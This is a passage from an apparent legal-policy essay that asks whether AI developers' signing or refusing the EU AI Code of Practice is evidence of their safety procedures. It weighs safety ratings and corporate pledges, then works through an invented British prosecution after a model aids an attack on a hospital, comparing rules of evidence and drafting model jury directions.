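The risk assessment grades are a better test because signing is not one of their indicators, and the institute's experts were asked to judge assessments that companies had carried out rather than their promises. Meta's D+ is clearly worse than the C+ of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but better than xAI's D- and Mistral's F. The experts credited Meta with more internal and external evaluations than before, and found "gaping holes" in xAI's.

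A likelihood ratio calculated from the index depends on which companies count as inadequate. If only the three with a failing overall grade (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) count, then one of the three, DeepSeek, stayed out of the safety chapter, compared with three of the other six. The ratio is about 0.7, so staying out would be evidence of *good* procedures. If Z.ai and Alibaba, which got a D- overall, also count, then three of the five inadequate companies stayed out, compared with one of the other four, and the ratio is 2.4. A judge who started with a 40% probability that a company's procedures were inadequate would end up at 31% on the first calculation and 62% on the second.

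Neither calculation is a serious estimate, because they cover only nine companies and only one of those publicly refused to sign. The other three that didn't sign are Chinese, and their choices may have more to do with where they are based than with how they test. The institute also concluded that even the best companies are far from adequate, which would leave no adequate companies for comparison. And because it relied mostly on public information, it could not always distinguish a company with poor procedures from one that has good procedures but doesn't disclose them.

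SaferAI's scores avoid the circularity because Stelling and colleagues did not score companies on whether they signed, although some of their criteria resemble the Code's provisions. The scores also help with timing because they cover a Meta framework from 2025, close to when the company refused to sign. Meta came fourth of the 12, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20% and Microsoft and Amazon at 18%. If Cohere, a Canadian developer on the Commission's first list of signatories, is included, the six full signatories average 22%, almost exactly Meta's score.

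Meta compares less favourably on safeguards and monitoring, the part of the rating closest to the hospital's claim. It scored 20%, compared with 41% for Anthropic, 38% for OpenAI and 27% for Google DeepMind. xAI scored 5%, the lowest of the 12 companies rated. The scores are for written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it writes. AI Lab Watch, an independent rating that also considers research and model documentation, put Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%.

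Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version in August 2025. The cyber abilities of its Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI had announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety chapter. A judge who knew all this would pay more attention to why xAI removed the thresholds than to its signature or any score.

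Two studies of transparency weakly support the pattern in the safety ratings. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found that signatories averaged 11.2 points more than the others. That figure appears to count xAI as a signatory and depends heavily on IBM, which scored 95. The gap falls to about 4 points without IBM, and rises to about 19 if IBM is included and xAI is counted as a non-signatory. An advantage of the study is that it looked at the models companies offered in May 2025, before the Code came out, so it is better evidence of which companies chose to sign than of how signing affected them.

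*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 39 models for German public authorities, found an even smaller gap in transparency, 27.6 for signatories against 26.3 for other providers, and called it marginal. Being open about a model is also different from making it safe, so neither study gives much evidence of whether a company would have stopped the attack on the hospital.

These ratings do not support a ratio as high as 4 for Meta's refusal. A ratio between 1 and 2 is easier to defend, since Meta trails its three closest American rivals but matches or beats several other companies that signed. A judge who started at 40% would end up between 40% and 57%. The refusal also dates from July 2025, so it is a poor guide to Meta's procedures at the time of an attack in late 2026. In the institute's index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions,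 while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

### The other pledges

Meta and xAI have both made other safety promises, which bear on why Meta refused to sign the Code. Both companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

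In substance, that last promise is about as demanding as anything in the Code's safety chapter. Meta's willingness to make it is some evidence against the theory that the company refuses safety commitments because it cannot meet them. Meta also kept its Seoul promise to publish its framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published one, and Stelling and colleagues name Mistral, which signed the Code, among those that failed to.

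However, the Seoul promises have proved easy to weaken. The institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Three of those four companies signed the Code, so the retreat does not distinguish Meta from the signatories.

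A less flattering reading of Meta's record is that perhaps it signs promises only when nobody will check them. Nobody could enforce the Seoul commitments, whereas a company that signs the Code's safety chapter must send documents to a regulator that can ask questions about them. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs. This also weakens the political explanation for Meta's refusal in Europe, because Meta was holding out against Washington too.

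Meta accepted the EU's labelling code and British monitoring of its Muse agent, which does not fit this pattern. But neither involves outsiders testing a model for dangerous abilities, so the hospital could argue that Meta specifically avoids that kind of scrutiny. Meta could answer that it already hires its own outside testers.

At the end of September 2026, Meta and xAI signed another pledge, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to Duball, the four-point plan calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review reports on the controls. The White House did not announce a way to enforce the pledge, which President Trump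 called "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

This pledge is almost no evidence of which companies have good procedures, because a full signatory of the Code like Anthropic, a partial signatory and a refuser all signed it. If companies with good and bad procedures are equally likely to sign something, the likelihood ratio is 1. The pledge also came 14 months after Meta refused to sign the Code and about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when any large developer would have found it awkward not to sign.

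Meta can now say that it accepts outside assessment and board oversight in principle, which makes it less likely that it refused to sign the Code because it opposed such checks. But it will find it harder to argue that those checks are unreasonable or go too far. If the attack on the hospital happened in early 2027 and Meta had still not arranged an outside assessment, the hospital's lawyers could point to a promise that Meta had made, which would be a better argument than its refusal to sign.

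## How would different rules of evidence decide the same case?

On the evidence so far, a court can infer little about a company's procedures from its refusal to sign, and even less from its signature. But a legislature could tell courts to give either one more weight. The effect of such rules is easiest to see by comparing three companies that behaved identically and differ only in what they signed.

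### An invented case

The facts and the offence in this example are invented. In it, Britain has enacted something like Slabe's proposal. Once the prosecution proves that a company's model caused serious harm, which can include helping criminals cause it, the company must prove on the balance of probabilities that it took reasonable precautions.

In March 2027 a developer releases a new model. Its own staff have spent four weeks testing whether the model can plan cyber-attacks with the safety filters switched off, and have rated the danger as manageable. Two qualified laboratories offered to test it, but the head of product turned them down at a meeting and nobody wrote down why. After the launch, the company watches for misuse around the clock and shuts down several groups of attackers within hours. In May one group gets through and uses the model to disable a hospital's computers for nine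 days, and two patients die.

The company clearly departed from the Code by turning down the laboratories. Neither of the Code's exceptions to outside testing applies, because the company did not search for evaluators and the model is more capable than any it has released. Samwald and colleagues let signatories replace many of the listed security measures, such as rules on network access, with others that achieve the same objective, but they included no such option for outside testing. A signatory therefore cannot meet this part of the Code by having a strong internal team.

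The developer could be any of three companies. The full signatory signed every chapter, and the partial signatory signed only the safety chapter. The refuser turned down the AI Office's invitation in 2025, called the Code an overreach, and never explained, publicly or in confidence, how it would comply with the AI Act instead.

Suppose the jury is impressed by the monitoring and thinks there is a 55% chance that the company's precautions as a whole were reasonable. It is less impressed by the testing and sees only a 45% chance that the internal tests made up for the lack of outside ones. These estimates do not take into account the company's choice about the Code.

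### Four possible rules

The simplest rule lets the jury weigh the Code freely alongside the other evidence. Britain already does this for corporate manslaughter. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, jurors may consider any health and safety guidance that relates to the alleged breach, and any other matter they think relevant. A company that refused to sign the Code could not keep it out of court on that ground. According to the law firm Howes Percival, safety enforcers often cite trade association guidance against employers who are not members. The prosecution would probably need an expert witness to introduce the Code. *Public documents*, part of an enforcement guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats ordinary guidance as inadmissible without one.

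Section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets a stricter rule. Failing to follow an approved code is not in itself an offence. But if the prosecution in a criminal trial proves that a defendant did not follow a relevant provision, the court must treat the point that provision covers as proved, unless the defendant satisfies the court that he complied with the law some other way. Employers do not sign these codes, so signing has no role. HSE (2024) tells employers that they are "free to take other action" under its ordinary guidance, but that an approved code has "special legal status".

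Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can approve all or part of a code that somebody else wrote, with a minister's consent. It must also publish a notice naming the legal duties the code covers. A British AI regulator with the same powers could therefore approve only the EU code's measure on outside testing.

Section 17 would need some redrafting for the invented offence because it applies to points that the prosecution has to prove, whereas in a failure-to-prevent case the company has to prove that its precautions were reasonable. An adapted version might provide that a company that ignored an approved measure loses its defence unless it proves that it dealt with the same matter adequately in another way, so good precautions on other matters would not be enough.

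The legislature could instead have courts presume that signatories that adhered to the Code took reasonable precautions, unless the prosecution proved otherwise. The AI Act contains no such presumption. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has described a presumption of conformity as a strong incentive to sign, but it mistakenly assumed that signatories get one.

Finally, a court could count an unexplained refusal against a company, as recital 104 of the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to do with online platforms.

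| Rule | Full signatory | Partial signatory | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury weighs the Code freely | Acquitted, narrowly | Acquitted, narrowly | Acquitted, narrowly, if the jury ignores the refusal |
| Breach of an approved code proves fault unless the company complied another way | Convicted | Convicted | Convicted |
| Signatories that adhere get a presumption in their favour | Acquitted, narrowly, without the presumption | Acquitted, narrowly, without the presumption | Acquitted, narrowly |
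| An unexplained refusal counts against the company | Acquitted, narrowly | Acquitted, narrowly | Probably convicted |

### Why the verdicts differ

Under free weighing, all three companies have a 55% case and need more than 50%. The signatures make no difference, because the two laboratories' offers already prove that all three companies knew about outside testing and could have obtained it.

The company that refused is at greater risk of conviction than the table suggests, because a jury that can weigh any evidence can also weigh the refusal. If jurors thought companies with poor procedures were 1.5 times as likely to refuse, which is within the range the published safety ratings could support, their 55% estimate would fall to 45% and they would convict. That would be a mistake, since they have already heard in detail how the company tested its model, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

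Under the section 17 rule, the company has to show that its internal tests were an adequate substitute for outside ones. It can no longer rely on its excellent monitoring, and on the evidence the tests are only 45% likely to have been adequate. All three companies lose for this reason.

The presumption for signatories has no effect in this case, because neither signatory adhered to the measure in dispute. A carelessly drafted version that applied to any company that signed would protect both of them, while the company that refused to sign would have to prove its defence, even though all three turned down the same laboratories.

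Under the last rule, the judge tells the jury to count the refusal against the company that refused, which is only a risk under free weighing. The rule should not apply to the two chapters the partial signatory left unsigned, since neither concerns cyber-attack tests.

### Like conduct, reasons to sign and better methods

The section 17 rule treats companies that act alike the same way, without the judge having to intervene. It also removes one reason not to sign, because a company gains nothing in court by staying out if the prosecution can use the Code against everyone. Signing would still bring it the Commission's increased trust. The danger is that companies would fight harder to keep the Code's wording vague, because its measures could help to convict them.

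The rule leaves some room for better methods, but less than it seems. A company with a new kind of internal test would have to prove to a jury that it was good enough, probably with no track record, while a company that hired outside evaluators would not have to prove anything about that measure. So a cautious lawyer would recommend the evaluators even if the new test was better.

A presumption for signatories that adhere to the Code would give companies the strongest reason to sign and to keep their promises. But if the facts were slightly different, it would treat companies unequally for the same conduct. Suppose all three companies had hired the laboratories, but doubts about some other precaution left the jury thinking there was a 45% chance that the companies' precautions were reasonable. Both signatories would probably be acquitted under the presumption, because the prosecution could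 not prove beyond reasonable doubt that their precautions were unreasonable. The refuser would be convicted despite having taken the same precautions.

The obvious fix is to give the presumption to any company that adheres to the Code, whether or not it signed. HSE similarly tells employers that if they follow the advice in its approved codes, they "will be doing enough" on the matters those codes cover. If the presumption worked this way, signing would lose its special advantage, although a company that had kept the Code's records could prove adherence much more easily. The new rule would still not help a company whose own methods were better than the Code's.

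Counting unexplained refusals against companies does worst of the four rules on equal treatment, because it is designed to treat companies differently even when they behaved the same. It would encourage signing, but some companies would sign out of fear without meaning to keep their promises, making the list of signatories even less informative. Companies could still use better methods if they explained them to the regulator. Many explanations would probably be a page of standard wording from a law firm, and courts would have to decide how much explanation is enough.

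Free weighing leaves the most room for better methods, because a company can defend any precaution on its merits. It gives companies little extra reason to sign. Its main weakness is unpredictability, because two juries could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

Free weighing is the best default, at least while the Code is new and courts have no experience with it. The section 17 rule could be added for a few measures that are specific enough to test and that most careful developers already follow. Outside testing before a major launch might be one of them.

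### Convicting a company despite a reasonable doubt

The serious objection to the section 17 rule is that it allows a jury to convict a company that may well be innocent. In the invented case, the jury convicts all three companies even though it thinks there is a 45% chance that the internal tests were good enough. In an ordinary criminal trial, a doubt that large would mean an acquittal. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, so a rule that makes a defendant prove something (a reverse burden) needs a justification.

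The leading English authority is *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). Mr Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger killed one of his subcontractors. Section 40 of the 1974 Act required him to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than he had done, and the jury convicted him. Trial judges had disagreed about whether section 40 was compatible with the Convention. One saw no "pressing social need to reverse the normal rules", according to the law firm CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*.

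The Court of Appeal accepted that a defendant "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists", but it upheld the reverse burden as justified, necessary and proportionate. It considered what the prosecution has to prove first, whether the defendant can easily prove his part, and how serious the threat to society is. The court reasoned that Mr Davies had chosen to work in a regulated field, knew what precautions he had taken, and did not face prison, and that the prosecution still had to prove that he owed a duty and had exposed someone to a risk.

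Most of this applies to AI developers at least as well as to a plant hire firm. Developers choose to release powerful models, they hold the test logs, and a company cannot go to prison. The prosecution would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which might be hard if the criminals had used several tools.

One difference counts against the section 17 rule, though. The judges in *Davies* pointed out that a defendant could show in any way he liked that he had done what was reasonably practicable. The adapted rule is narrower, because it makes the company defend its departure from one particular measure. That is fair only if the company could tell whether it was following the measure. Turning down every laboratory is an obvious departure. But if a company gave evaluators 12 days, when the Code asks only for "adequate" time, it should not have to prove its innocence because a prosecutor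 thinks 12 days was too few.

Defendants have tried to overturn *Davies* since then. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), a nursing home company faced trial after a resident died from scalds in a bath. Its barrister argued that safety inspectors now have ample powers to investigate and can prove their own case. He also pointed out that prosecutors must prove dangerous driving in the normal way, although road safety matters just as much to the public. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in 2008, by which time the maximum penalty for individuals included two years in prison.

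These arguments still matter to a legislature writing a new offence, because it can choose a milder rule than the harshest one the courts would allow. The main alternative is an evidential burden, under which the company would only have to produce enough evidence to make its precautions a live issue. The prosecution would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Under this rule, all three companies in the invented case would be acquitted.

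The judges in *Davies* rejected this for workplace safety. They thought the trial would focus on what the authorities said should have been done, when Parliament had wanted it to focus on what the defendant did. They also worried about complicated cases where only the defendant has the relevant expertise. That worry is stronger for AI than for a nursing home, because an inspector can examine a faulty bath valve but may need the developer's help just to run the version of the model that the criminals used.

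A reverse burden seems defensible if the only defendant is a company, the only penalty is a fine, and the measure is specific. If the offence also covered individual managers who could go to prison, an evidential burden would be better, even though the courts might accept a reverse burden.

### Punishing a lawful choice

The rule against unexplained refusals would leave a company that refused worse off in a criminal trial for doing something the law expressly permits, since the AI Act allows companies to comply without the Code. Jurors who hear that a company rejected a safety code may also decide that it does not care about safety, and judge everything else they hear in that light. English judges can exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair, and a defence lawyer would have a good case for excluding evidence of the refusal.

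The best reply is that English law already lets juries hold some lawful choices against a defendant. A suspect may stay silent in a police interview, but since 1994 jurors have been able to draw conclusions if he later relies on a fact he could reasonably have mentioned. They cannot convict on his silence alone. A rule that counted refusal to sign against a company could have the same limit, and a company could avoid the rule by writing to the AI Office to explain what it does instead.

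The comparison is helpful but not very close. The police question a suspect about a particular crime and warn him that his silence may harm his defence. The company in the invented case refused to sign a document with 40 measures almost two years before the attack, and nobody warned it that a British jury might hear about the refusal. A legislature could deal with the lack of warning by applying the rule only to companies that decline a fresh invitation after the law takes effect, but it could do little about the gap between the refusal and the attack.

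Even with both safeguards, the rule would matter only in close cases. A refusal is too weak to convict a company with strong evidence of good precautions, and the prosecution does not need it against a company with none. It would change the verdict for a company whose case was otherwise just good enough to win, as the refuser's was. Weak and prejudicial evidence does the most harm in such cases.

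### Departures from the fraud guidance

Britain's guidance on the offence of failing to prevent fraud shows how free weighing can apply to an official document. According to the Home Office, a company that departs from the suggested procedures does not automatically lose its defence, because a court may find that different procedures were reasonable. Even a company that follows all the guidance can be convicted if its business carries an unusual risk that it did not address.

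A court that treated the Code this way would reject both the section 17 rule and the presumption for signatories, but would still take departures from the Code seriously. The Home Office expects a company that decides not to act on a particular risk to record the decision and the name and position of the person who authorised it. It also says a company will rarely be able to justify making no risk assessment at all.

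All three companies in the invented case assessed the risk, but none recorded why the head of product turned the laboratories away. Under the Home Office's approach, that missing record would hurt them more than the departure itself. If the head of product had written that the laboratories could not start until June and explained why the internal tests were enough, the jury would have a reason to examine. Without a recorded reason, it may well suspect the company just wanted to launch on time.

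The company that refused to sign could have written the same note, and it would have carried as much weight in court as the signatories' notes.

### What a judge could tell the jury

Free weighing depends heavily on what the judge tells the jurors, since they could easily give a signature or a refusal too much weight. English judges take their wording from the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. It has no direction for an AI offence, but courts already use two-step directions where a defendant has something to prove. In a planning case reported by Estates Gazette, the prosecution had to show that the defendant had disobeyed a valid enforcement notice, and the defendant then had to show that he had done everything he could reasonably be expected to do.

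The invented case needs the same two steps, and the standard of proof changes between them. That could confuse people. A survey by McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026), in *Are you sure?*, found a serious risk that jurors take "sure", the usual word for the criminal standard, to mean "absolutely certain". A juror who carried that idea over to the company's defence would expect far too much of it. All three juries could therefore hear the same opening:

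> The prosecution must make you sure that the company developed and deployed this model, and that the model caused serious harm. If you are not sure of both, find the company not guilty. If you are sure, ask whether the company took reasonable precautions. The company must persuade you that it did, but only has to show that this is more likely than not. You have heard about a European code of practice that calls for outside experts to test models like this one. The code is not the law here, and a company can take reasonable precautions without following it. You may use it to help you decide which precautions were available and sensible at the time.

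For the full signatory, the judge could add:

> This company signed the code. You may consider that when you decide whether it knew about outside testing and thought it workable. Its signature does not prove that it was careful. If you find that it broke a promise in the code, that does not prove that its precautions were unreasonable. To decide whether they were, you should consider everything it did.

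The partial signatory's jury needs the same advice about the safety chapter, and a warning to ignore the others:

> This company signed the part of the code that deals with safety, which includes outside testing. You may take that into account when you decide whether it knew about such testing and thought it workable, but neither signing that part nor breaking a promise made in it settles whether the company was careful. The company did not sign the parts on transparency and copyright, but you may not hold that against it because those parts have nothing to do with this case.

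The refuser's jury could hear this:

> This company did not sign the code. It had a legal right not to, and companies may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Do not conclude from the refusal that the company's precautions were poor. You may still ask whether it should have arranged outside testing, just as you would if it had signed.

The jury direction for the company that refused to sign is suitable only if the prosecution cannot connect the refusal to how the company tested its model. If an executive's email connected them, the judge would have to reword the direction and let the jury consider why the company refused.
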